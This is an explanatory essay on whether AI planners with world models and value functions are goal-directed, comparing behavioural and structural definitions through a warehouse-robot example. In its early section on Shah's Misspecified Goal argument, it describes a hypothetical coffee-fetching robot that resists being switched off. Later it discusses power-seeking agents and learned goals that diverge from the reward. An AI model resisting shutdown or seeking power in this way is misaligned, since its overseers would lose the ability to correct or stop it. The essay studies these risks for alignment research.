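# Whether goal-directedness is a meaningful property of AI agents built as planners with explicit objectives

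## How a planning agent works, and the claim that it is goal-directed by design

In the everyday sense, a system is goal-directed, roughly, if it acts to bring about some outcome. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, have tried since 2018 to define the term more precisely. They have not settled on a definition, which makes it hard to say whether many AI systems have goals at all. The question looks easier for agents that engineers build as planners, with one component that predicts the consequences of actions and another that scores those consequences. An agent of this sort may seem to have a goal simply because of how it works. Whether that is right depends partly on what "goal" means, but also on which goal a planner has, how much of its behaviour that goal explains, and whether goals of this kind are the ones that give people reason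 to worry.

The worry about goal-directed AI is older than the search for a definition of goal-directedness. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) wrote down an argument that he kept hearing in conversation but could find no good citation for, and called it the Misspecified Goal argument. A very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals differ even slightly from what its designers meant, it will end up working against people. A stock example is a robot with the goal of fetching coffee. Although nobody gave it the goal of staying on, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Someone using the argument can thus predict, from the goal alone, what the robot will do in a situation it has never been in.

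Shah accepted the argument for systems that do have goals, but found it hard to tell which systems those are. People tend to describe anything clever as "pursuing a goal" when they do not understand how it works, and they often drop the description once they do. If talk of goals describes something real about a system, we should take seriously the prediction that it will resist being switched off, but if such talk reflects only the observer's ignorance, it gives little ground for that prediction. Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI therefore came to depend on what goal-directedness is.

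### The parts of a planner

A warehouse robot must fetch a parcel. It stands at a junction where four corridors begin, A, B, C and D, and only C leads to the parcel.

The robot's policy is the mapping from each situation it could be in to the action it takes there. Every agent has a policy, whatever its internal workings. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, allow a policy to be a simple lookup table or to involve an explicit search, so the word doesn't indicate how an agent chooses its actions.

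The reward function is the rule that produces a score from events, and the agent learns from that score. In the warehouse, it outputs 1 at the moment the gripper closes on the right parcel and 0 at all other times. The textbook says that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This is the normal way of talking in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

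Reward on its own is not much help at the junction. Whichever corridor the robot enters, its first step earns exactly nothing. What the robot needs is an estimate of the reward that lies further off, and the value function supplies it. In the textbook definition, the value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

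V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here rₙ is the reward that arrives n steps from now, E is the expected (average) amount, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a parcel five steps away is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a parcel nine steps away is worth 0.39. The definition is exact, but a robot has only a learned approximation of it. "Value function" here always means that learned component, which scores predicted states or plans and so determines which plan ranks highest.

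The world model predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action or follows a given plan, but not how good the result will be. Engineers can therefore train it on data that contains no rewards and then use it to optimise any reward function, an advantage that Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) applies this separation to an agent that faces a series of tasks. For each new task, the agent keeps its knowledge of how the world behaves and optimises a different reward function.

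The remaining part, the planner, proposes courses of action, uses the world model to predict their results, and picks the one that the value function scores highest. "Planner" can also mean a whole agent built around such a part.

### One decision, step by step

At the junction the planner proposes four plans, each to drive to the end of a different corridor. The world model predicts where each plan leads and how many steps it takes. The value function then scores each end state. The end of a wrong corridor still has some value, since the robot could go back and take corridor C. The dead end in corridor A, for instance, is eight steps from the parcel (three back to the junction and five down corridor C), so its value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

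The drive also takes time, so the planner discounts the value of each end state by the number of steps needed to reach it. In general, the score of a d-step plan is the sum of the discounted rewards that the world model predicts along the way, plus γᵈ times the value of the last predicted state. None of the four plans earns any reward before its last state, so only the second term matters here. The figures below assume that the learned value function is perfectly accurate.

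| Plan | Predicted result | Steps to get there | Value of that state | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | Dead end, no parcel | 3 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Corridor B | Loading bay, no parcel | 2 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Corridor C | Parcel in the gripper | 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Corridor D | Charging station, no parcel | 4 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Corridor C has the highest score, so the robot turns into it, even though it is the longest of the four. A robot that chose the shortest drive would have gone to the loading bay.

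The robot takes only the first of the five steps, checks where it is, and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Suppose the camera shows a forklift standing in the corridor. The planner proposes driving straight on, for which the world model predicts a collision and no parcel, with a value of 0. It also proposes waiting, for which the world model predicts that the forklift will leave after two steps and the robot will have the parcel four steps later. Six steps at γ = 0.9 give a value of 0.53, so the robot waits. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a version of this loop in which the agent may carry out the first few actions of its plan, rather than just the first, before it looks again.

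Replanning takes computing time at every step, but it makes the agent less vulnerable to bad forecasts. A planner's current choice can also depend on what it assumes about its later observations, as an example in Murphy's survey shows. An agent can go down for a certain payoff of 20, or go up and land in one of two places with equal probability. In one place the right next move is up again, and in the other it is down. The right move pays 30 and the wrong one pays 0. An agent that must fix both moves in advance can expect only 15 from going up, so it goes down and takes the 20. An agent that plans on seeing where it lands goes up and gets 30 every time. Replanning alone does not produce this result, because a planner that scores only fixed sequences will already have gone down at the first step.

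The planner can try every plan when there are only four corridors, but ten junctions in a row with four ways on from each give 4¹⁰ plans, just over a million, so real planners search selectively. A common technique, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, draws a new batch resembling those, and repeats. Board-game programs more often use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the branches that have looked good so far or that it has hardly tried.

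Robotics researchers are now building such planners, though not always with a value function learned from reward. *LaLa-World* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method to plan robot movements. The user supplies a picture of the desired end state, and a plan's score is the squared distance between that picture and the predicted end state, after a neural network has turned both into lists of numbers. In *Grounded World Model*, by Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), the user states the goal in words, and the planner scores each predicted future by how closely it matches them. In simulation the planner solved 87% of 288 tasks with instructions and scenes new to it, while ten models trained to go directly from images and instructions to actions averaged 22%. In both systems the scoring rule is an explicit objective, meaning that it is an identifiable part of the system and not just something an observer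 infers from behaviour.

### A robot that looks things up

A second robot at the same junction follows a table of rules and has no world model, value function or planner. One rule tells it to take corridor C at this junction, and others cover the forklift and whatever else the engineers thought of. In the warehouse as it is now, this robot turns into corridor C, waits for the forklift and picks up the parcel just as the planner does, so an onlooker could not tell the two apart.

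The two robots behave differently when somebody moves the parcel to the end of corridor A. Once the planner's world model registers the move, the scores change and the robot takes corridor A, without anyone editing an instruction about corridors. The second robot keeps driving down corridor C until someone rewrites the line. Shah gives a similar example of two tic-tac-toe programs, one that searches for the best move and one that reads its moves from a giant table. Both play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, only the searching program still plays well.

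Many real agents fall between the two robots. A model-free agent learns to act, or to score actions, without a separate world model to plan with. At the junction, such a robot might hold four learned numbers, 0.31, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.25, one for each corridor, and take the corridor with the highest. These are exactly the planner's scores, but they come from past experience of what tended to follow each choice, not from predicting a dead end or a loading bay. An agent can also use a world model only during training, by practising on imagined episodes, and then react without planning when it has to act. Murphy's survey calls this background planning, in contrast to the warehouse robot's decision-time planning.

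### Byrnes's claim

In March 2021 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, published *My AGI Threat Model*, which describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) might be developed and then go wrong. Shah had been urging researchers to describe such scenarios concretely, and Byrnes presented his as more specific than those already published. A day later he reposted it as *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*, because he thought the danger justified starting work long before anyone could build AGI.

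The system Byrnes assumed is the warehouse planner on a vastly larger scale. Its three learned parts are a world model, a value function and a "planner / actor". A fourth part, the "reward function calculator", produces the rewards from which the value function learns. Byrnes gave two main reasons for expecting AGI to look like this. First, it would be a natural extension of existing systems such as MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by tree search. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, which had to be given the rules, MuZero learns its own world model by training it to predict rewards, values and good moves. Second, he believes human intelligence works more or less this way, which would make the design a proven route to general intelligence and neuroscience a second path to it.

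The assumed system has two features that the warehouse robot lacks. Its value function scores concepts inside the world model, including abstract ones, so "differentiate both sides of the equation" can have its own value. All three learned parts also keep learning after deployment. Byrnes argued that this is unavoidable if the system is to break problems into smaller ones. If the value function gives a high score to inventing a better microscope, and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make one possible, the value function must learn to score the smaller laser highly too, or the system will never work on it.

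Byrnes wrote that a system of this kind makes foresighted plans, using the world model to predict what would happen and the value function to judge whether it would be desirable. He noted that there had been much discussion of what goal-directedness is, but called that discussion moot "in this particular case" because AGI of this type will be "obviously goal-directed by design". He did not define goal-directedness. He relied on the description of the architecture to support the claim, and critics can dispute the steps he left implicit.

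The qualification limits Byrnes's claim to one architecture, so he was not saying that every capable AI system has goals or that the search for a definition was pointless in general. He makes a similar division in the *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a revision of a series he first published in 2022. He still assumes an agent that plans with a learned model and has a slot in its source code for a reward function. He treats language models, which in his view get most of their abilities by imitating human text, as a profoundly different class of algorithm.

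In the next sentence of the 2021 essay, he added that the system's goals will depend on the current state of its value function, which it learns from reward. On this account, a planner's goal need not be what its reward function rewards, and the goal can change as the planner learns. Suppose an accident of training led the warehouse robot's value function to score the charging station above the parcel. The reward function would still output 1 for the parcel and 0 for everything else, and the world model would predict as accurately as before, but the robot would drive down corridor D.

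## Goal-directedness defined by behaviour

Under a behavioural definition, two systems that act alike in every situation they could meet are equally goal-directed, whatever goes on inside them. The planning robot and the robot with the table of rules act identically until somebody moves the parcel, and only that difference in behaviour counts. The definition is attractive because an observer can apply it without examining a system's internals, whether the system is a cat, a torpedo or a neural network that nobody understands. However, a given stretch of behaviour tends to fit many goals, and some goal will fit the behaviour of anything at all.

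### The cybernetic account

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study objects through their inputs and outputs, without examining their internal structure. They defined behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but used examples to show that the distinction was still useful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way and was made for a purpose, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

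The torpedo works by negative feedback. The gap between its course and the target controls its steering, so a deviation produces a correction. A frog that strikes at a fly gets no such signal once it has started to move. Some systems with feedback also predict. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The warehouse planner, which waits because it predicts that the forklift will leave, belongs in this group.

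Later philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without words like "purpose". Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that they relied on two properties. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. The planner is both plastic and persistent with respect to having the parcel. The designer's intentions are irrelevant on this account, so a weapon that reliably hunts down the wrong people is directed at killing them, even if its maker did not intend this.

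Systems that fail to reach their goals are harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light but overcorrects, overshooting by more each time until it misses the light altogether. This machine is not goal-directed if a system must reach its goal to qualify. Without that requirement, an observer needs some other way to tell what the goal is. Tugby uses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when nothing comes out. The cat could be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with hoping for a bird.

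An obvious repair is to say that catching a mouse is the cat's goal if the cat would chase and catch a mouse that appeared. Tugby argues that this runs into the same counterexamples as attempts to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. Suppose the cat's owner would hold out some salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. One could add that the cat's psychological state has to stay the same during the chase, but then the definition would depend on the cat's internal states, which it was supposed to avoid.

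Defining goals by behaviour also fails in some cases. A bird of prey might want to kill but only ever wound because shadows confuse it, and its behaviour would then fit the goal of wounding. A cat waiting at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one turned up, although it isn't waiting for cream. Adding that the system would reach its goal "unless an obstacle prevented it" doesn't help. Nobody could list all the obstacles, and if an obstacle is defined as whatever prevents success, the claim is trivially true.

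Tugby does not claim to have shown that every definition of this kind must fail. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains what a system would do rather than merely summarising it. The counterexamples matter less to a warehouse engineer, who can choose a range of parcel positions and obstacles and test the robot on those. But this would only test one robot over that range, and would not define goal-directedness. Cases where a robot fails at its goal would also remain a problem, because a robot whose weak gripper drops every parcel behaves just like one whose goal is to touch parcels.

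### Goals as a way of predicting

The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves it unclear who is interpreting and what makes an interpretation good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett addressed this question in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one supposes that the computer has certain information and goals, and predicts that it will make the most reasonable move given these. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did best by assuming that the machine would play well.

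At that point Dennett regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic and did not claim that the computer really had desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. He saw that this definition might include too much. Someone could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and would always be right in predicting that it will not move. He answered that the stance gains us nothing here, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

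The planner is different because knowing its goal lets an observer make new predictions about its behaviour. If someone puts the parcel where it has never been before, a visitor who knows only that the robot is after the parcel, and can see where the parcel is, will predict that the robot takes the shortest clear route to it, without having to calculate any discounted values.

An engineer could calculate the values, though, and would not need to mention goals. It would be strange if the robot had a goal for the visitor and none for the engineer. Dennett discusses a version of this worry, which he credits to Robert Nozick, about Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle. They could foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not also see that countless other movements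 would have placed the same order, with much the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that anyone is free not to use the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal sometimes works worse than the alternatives. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it learned can guess that it will do badly against tactics it never met in training, such as standing still to turn invisible. That weakness can't be predicted from the description "it is trying to win". Prediction from a goal can therefore work well in some situations and badly in others, and Dennett did not specify how much success is enough for a system to count as having a goal.

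According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, since even the operator of an agent that books the wrong flight will ask what it was trying to do. A mathematical account would still need precise definitions of "goal" and "belief". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from mechanisms. Dennett's argument about the Martians counts against the strongest reading of this conclusion. Two observers who agree on the goal, the situations and the rival explanation can check whether the goal or the rival explanation predicts behaviour better, though they may well disagree about those choices.

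### Changing the rules

Shah proposes that an agent is goal-directed if there is some goal such that we can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He illustrates why the circumstances must be new with two tic-tac-toe programs, one that searches for its moves and one that reads them from a table.

The searching program uses minimax. It follows each possible move through to the end of the game, assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. When it has two marks in a row and the third square is free, it completes the row, and the table lists the same move. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the search gives that move the worst possible score because the program takes the rules as an input, but the table still lists the move.

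A behavioural definition distinguishes the two programs only because the reversed game is among the situations they could meet. Adding a second table for the reversed game would remove the difference. This would be easy, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, boards. The enlarged program would play both games as well as minimax does and would count as equally goal-directed over that range of situations.

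A defender of the behavioural view can accept this. No memory could hold a table for everything that might happen in a real warehouse, so a system that copes with all of it must be doing something other than looking up answers. This is a good reason to expect very flexible systems to use some kind of internal search or reasoning. But the limit on memory only restricts what engineers can build, and the definition would still count a complete table as being as goal-directed as the planner.

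Shah also had to restrict what counts as a goal. An agent that always picks actions whose names start with the letter A is easy to predict in new circumstances, but hardly anyone would say it is pursuing a goal in the sense that causes concern. He wanted to include goals like human well-being and exclude "pick actions that start with A" and "follow this particular policy", but said he did not know how to draw the line in theory.

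### When everything maximises something

One could try to use decision theory to distinguish goal-directed systems from others. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A system would then count as goal-directed if its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function.

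Shah's objection is that every system meets this condition. Take any system at all, let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and anything that ever acted differently would score less. A robot with a broken wheel that spins on the spot at the junction is a perfect maximiser of a function that gives 1 for spinning and 0 for driving down a corridor. The same goes for Dennett's lectern. We can write the function down only if we already know everything the system will do, so the function can't help us predict the system's behaviour.

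If a spinning robot maximises expected utility, then an AI can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed. Some people had inferred that any sufficiently intelligent AI would be goal-directed from coherence arguments, which support the view that a rational agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. In one such argument, someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. A trader can sell them three swaps in a row, leaving them with the fruit they started with and three pence less.

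The natural response is to allow only some utility functions. Allowing only functions of the state of the world, with no mention of the robot's own actions, helps more than requiring a short description, because "always spin" is as short as "get the parcel". The best candidate for the spinning robot's goal is then being at the junction, and we can test this by pushing the robot down a corridor to see if it comes back. But somebody has to choose the restriction, because mathematics alone does not justify it.

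Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, granted that any behaviour could be coherent. For example, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is not necessarily incoherent, since she may have wanted to visit. But Grace objected that Shah's argument concerns which behaviour is logically possible, whereas we want to know which is likely. She pointed out that coherence arguments apply to behaviour together with the preferences that produce it. If those preferences conflict, there is a reason to change them, even if an outsider could make sense of the behaviour.

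One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The program may value agreeing to salespeople's offers, in which case nothing has gone wrong. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to become more consistent. Its makers also have a reason to make it more consistent, and a more consistent competitor would have an advantage over it.

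Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed, because a system that stops working against itself pushes harder in one direction. For example, a system that used to value a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. She offers this as a guess and acknowledges that the pressure towards consistency may be weak, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubts that this pressure would affect a system with nothing like preferences.

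Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who shared Shah's doubts, replied that Grace had not explained what these inner preferences are. Her closest attempt, in a footnote, describes them as something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, which again defines them by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points have something to do with health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor would make little progress designing an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points. In his view, we do not yet know what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility, and we can hardly understand goals without understanding their role in an agent's thinking.

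Ngo's objection seems right as a point about definitions. Grace imagines two parked cars, one holding a contented couple and the other a couple who can't agree where to go. The cars behave alike, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve. To tell the cars apart, we have to look inside or wait until the second couple settles the argument and drives off. The pressure Grace describes may well turn a system with weak goals into one with strong goals, but that doesn't help us recognise a system whose goals are still weak.

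### Five tests for the warehouse robot

Despite these disputes, five expectations recur in alignment researchers' writing on goal-directedness. A goal has to be narrower than an arbitrary utility function. The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical explanation, the better it should adapt to change, and the further ahead it should look. Finally, a system needs only a little ability to reach its goal in order to have one, but its efficiency should rise with its goal-directedness.

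| Expectation | Planner | Robot with a table of rules |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted kind of goal | "Parcel in the gripper" describes the warehouse and not the robot's own moves | Once the parcel moves, only "follow the table" still fits |
| Prediction from the goal | Gives the route in a new layout without any arithmetic | Reading the table is as easy and more accurate |
| Adaptation | Takes corridor A when the parcel moves there | Copes only with changes that the table covers |
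| Looking ahead | Depends on the discount factor | As far as the person who wrote the table looked |
| Competence | Reaches the parcel in five steps without a detour | Just as efficient until the parcel moves |

The planner does well, but its result for looking ahead depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the robot has enough battery to fetch only one of two parcels, an ordinary one five steps away with a reward of 1 and an urgent one twenty steps away with a reward of 3. With γ = 0.9, the near parcel is worth 0.59 and the far one 3 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.36, so the robot fetches the near one. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.95 and 2.45, so it fetches the far one. An observer who had only seen the robot fetch single parcels could not tell which value of γ it used, because the shortest route scores highest under both.

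Looking ahead mainly concerns alignment researchers, who worry about systems that make long-term plans. Rosenblueth and colleagues consider a torpedo purposeful even if it only corrects its present error. The expectation about competence, however, agrees well with Dennett's view. A bad chess player is trying to win just as much as a good one, provided the play is good enough for an observer to recognize the player's goal.

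None of the five has a threshold above which an agent counts as goal-directed. All of them also assume that the observer already has a particular goal to test, and the agent's behaviour is little help in choosing one.

### One behaviour, opposite objectives

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong studied how a machine might work out what people want by watching them. They split an agent into a reward function and a procedure that turns it into a policy. The procedure can be irrational, since it has to account for all of a person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to recover both parts from it.

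Let R be the planner's score for each corridor, and let −R be the same number with its sign changed.

| Corridor | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.25 |

A robot that maximises R takes corridor C. A second robot has −R as its objective but always picks the option with the lowest score, so it also takes corridor C. If the parcel moves to corridor A, then A has the highest value of R and the lowest value of −R, and both robots go there. The first robot always does as well as it can by its own objective, while the second does as badly as it can by its own. Yet they act alike in every possible situation, so no further observation of their behaviour can tell them apart.

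The stronger, general result is that for any policy and any reward function, some procedure produces that policy from that reward function. One such procedure ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. An observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation therefore still can't rule out any reward function.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit the same data, does not help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so the perverse robot is about as simple as the sensible one. Some of the simplest explanations are degenerate. One describes an agent that takes the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for everything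 else. This reward is the empty utility function again. A realistic account of a human is longer because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number can shift the price someone will pay for chocolate.

This part of the argument is less secure than the result about policies. Program length depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one, and they conjecture that realistic explanations are complex. The example of the two robots with opposite signs does not depend on that conjecture.

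Both descriptions give the same answer about where the robot will go, so the ambiguity is harmless for prediction, but it matters to anyone who wants to act on the robot's goal. An assistant that took −R to be the robot's goal would try to help by hiding the parcel. An engineer who kept −R as the objective and replaced the perverse procedure with a competent one would get a robot that avoids parcels.

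People attribute goals to one another all the time and often agree, so they must be relying on premises besides observation and simplicity, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. Dennett uses one openly when he starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers his estimate only as circumstances require. That assumption rules out the perverse robot and its objective. It is easy to defend for the warehouse planner, because engineers wrote the code that picks the highest score, but this defence relies on the planner's code rather than its behaviour.

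### What behaviour can establish

Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under ideal conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the observer must be able to see everything relevant and design the test environments, and the agent must be a perfect maximiser that generalises perfectly to new environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. A planner with a learned world model and a learned value function won't meet them exactly either, but an engineer can at least change its environment and observe how it behaves.

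Even under imperfect conditions, a behavioural definition can support the claim that, over a stated range of situations and assuming the system is roughly rational, one goal predicts what it does better than the available alternatives. This claim can be true of a system that nobody understands, and researchers have built numerical measures on it. It is also close to what the argument about the coffee-fetching robot requires, because resisting the off switch is behaviour. But that argument is about the first time someone reaches for the switch. Until then, a planner and a large enough lookup table could have behaved identically, and their past behaviour alone would not show which of them would resist.

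## Goal-directedness defined by internal workings

Under a structural definition, goal-directedness depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A planner therefore differs from a lookup table big enough to match its behaviour, even if nobody ever tries to switch either one off. Byrnes's claim relies on such a definition, because he inferred that a planner is goal-directed from its parts, not from anything it had done. A structural definition must still specify which internal processes count, and existing proposals classify several kinds of system differently.

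### Search with an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. The paper distinguishes what a system optimises for from what it was optimised to do. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, and the cap itself runs no search. Most image classifiers also run no search when they label pictures, even though a training algorithm has adjusted them until they make few errors.

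The bottle cap maximises the empty utility function that fits any system. This doesn't make it goal-directed under the structural definition, because the cap neither contains that function nor searches for ways to score well on it.

The warehouse planner meets the definition because it searches through plans and its value function is an identifiable component. Hubinger and colleagues list planning algorithms among their examples of optimisers. The robot with the table of rules does not meet the definition, but the robot with four learned numbers is harder to place. It compares four possible outputs and takes the one with the highest number, which is arguably a very small search, but it does not work out what any of the corridors leads to.

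The definition also includes gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to improve a score, although hardly anyone worries that gradient descent will resist being switched off. Richard Ngo complained in 2020 that the definition does not distinguish such local optimisers from planners such as humans. He also found the idea of explicit representation tricky. It is easy to apply to a component that engineers wrote, but it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

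Hubinger and colleagues cared about search because they expected a system that computes its actions from an objective to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar surroundings. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The planner is therefore an optimiser by definition, but concluding that it will consistently pursue one goal requires a further assumption.

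### Ngo's six traits

Ngo proposed a more demanding account. He was interested in agents that would seek power as a means to their goals, even when this led to extreme outcomes, and he listed six traits that make an agent goal-directed in this sense.

| Trait | What it involves | The warehouse planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | The world model tracks the robot's own position, but little else about it |
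| Planning | Considering a wide range of plans, including long ones | Four plans, the longest of five steps |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | The value function scores the predicted end states |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future | One warehouse, and at γ = 0.9 a reward thirty steps away counts for only 4% |
| Coherence | Internal unity behind the plan it judges best | A single planner picks a single plan |
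| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | The robot plans again after every step |

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offered the list as a starting point, not a precise or complete account. He thought a calculator probably has none of the traits, while a satnav that steers drivers around traffic jams is consequentialist to a limited extent. The warehouse planner is strong on consequentialism and flexibility, which follow almost directly from its design, but weak on self-awareness and scale, which depend on what its world model covers and how heavily it discounts the future. Unlike a simple robot, an AI trained only on third-person data could have a very sophisticated world model that left out the AI itself.

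It is debatable whether scale belongs on the list. The post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls an agent goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. It leaves out far-sightedness, arguing that far-sighted agents are more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, and that their mechanisms may differ only in a single discount parameter. The robot with two parcels to choose from fits this description, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 was enough to send it after the distant one. The disagreement arises partly because Ngo was describing the agents that people have reason to fear, and the value of γ matters a great deal for that purpose.

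Ngo also doubted that anyone could learn much about a very advanced system's thinking from its high-level design. He predicted that an AGI trained without a world model would end up planning with an implicit one anyway. If engineers did give it a world model, he expected the model to become so abstract and hierarchical that the architecture would reveal very little about the system's reasoning. This is a problem for anyone who applies a structural definition by looking at an engineer's diagram, because the definition is about the computation that actually takes place and the diagram is only evidence of it. That evidence is excellent for the warehouse robot, but on Ngo's view it would be weak for AGI, which is what Byrnes was writing about.

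### Shimi's case for behaviour

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that goal-directedness should be defined by a system's behaviour rather than its internal structure. He accepted that researchers usually have to examine a system's internals to work out what it will do, but he thought the internals only help them calculate how goal-directed it is. In his view, people ask whether an AI is goal-directed to predict whether it will be safe and able to compete with other designs, and both depend only on its behaviour. If two systems behaved alike but differed in goal-directedness, he reasoned, goal-directedness would no longer predict these properties.

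Ngo replied that goal-directedness was never supposed to determine safety by itself. Ngo compared it to anger, noting that two people can be equally angry but not equally dangerous, because one is tired and goes to sleep instead of starting a fight. Ngo also argued that a behavioural definition would miss much of what anger is, since angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry. Shimi answered that if he only wants to know whether Ngo will punch him, the difference between real and pretended anger doesn't matter as long as both would produce the same actions in every possible situation. He conceded that his original argument probably failed, but still wanted to count systems with the same behaviour as equally goal-directed.

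John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, identified the gap in the argument. Although safety depends only on behaviour, whatever we use to predict safety could be a cause of that behaviour. A doctor who cares only about whether a patient will cough can still define an infection by the bacteria in the patient's lungs. Wentworth thought that goals cause behaviour in much the same way. He added that goal-directedness is only one possible cause of danger, because an AI could also do harm as nuclear weapons can, by making large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it.

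Wentworth had a second reason to look beyond the behaviour of AI systems. Alignment aims to build AI that does what people want, so researchers need an account of what it means for a person to want something. Shimi replied that his questions were about AI, but he accepted Wentworth's other criticisms. He had also come to see that his opponents might care only about behaviour. They thought that specifying which behaviour matters might itself require looking at a system's internals. Shimi still disagreed, but said he had no conclusive argument.

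The dispute was partly about how seriously to take the giant lookup table. Ngo could not see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike without giving them basically the same cognition, and he thought it misleading to shape an everyday concept around a case that nobody will meet. He preferred the real example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go by searching through many possible continuations before each move. Its value network is still very good at Go without the search. It would be hard to tell the two apart just by watching them play, but knowing that only one searches is very useful for predicting how they will handle new positions.

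Shimi could accept all of this, because he had allowed using a system's internals to predict its behaviour. The AlphaGo example shows that researchers should look inside a system, but Wentworth's point about causes is needed to support defining goal-directedness by what they find there.

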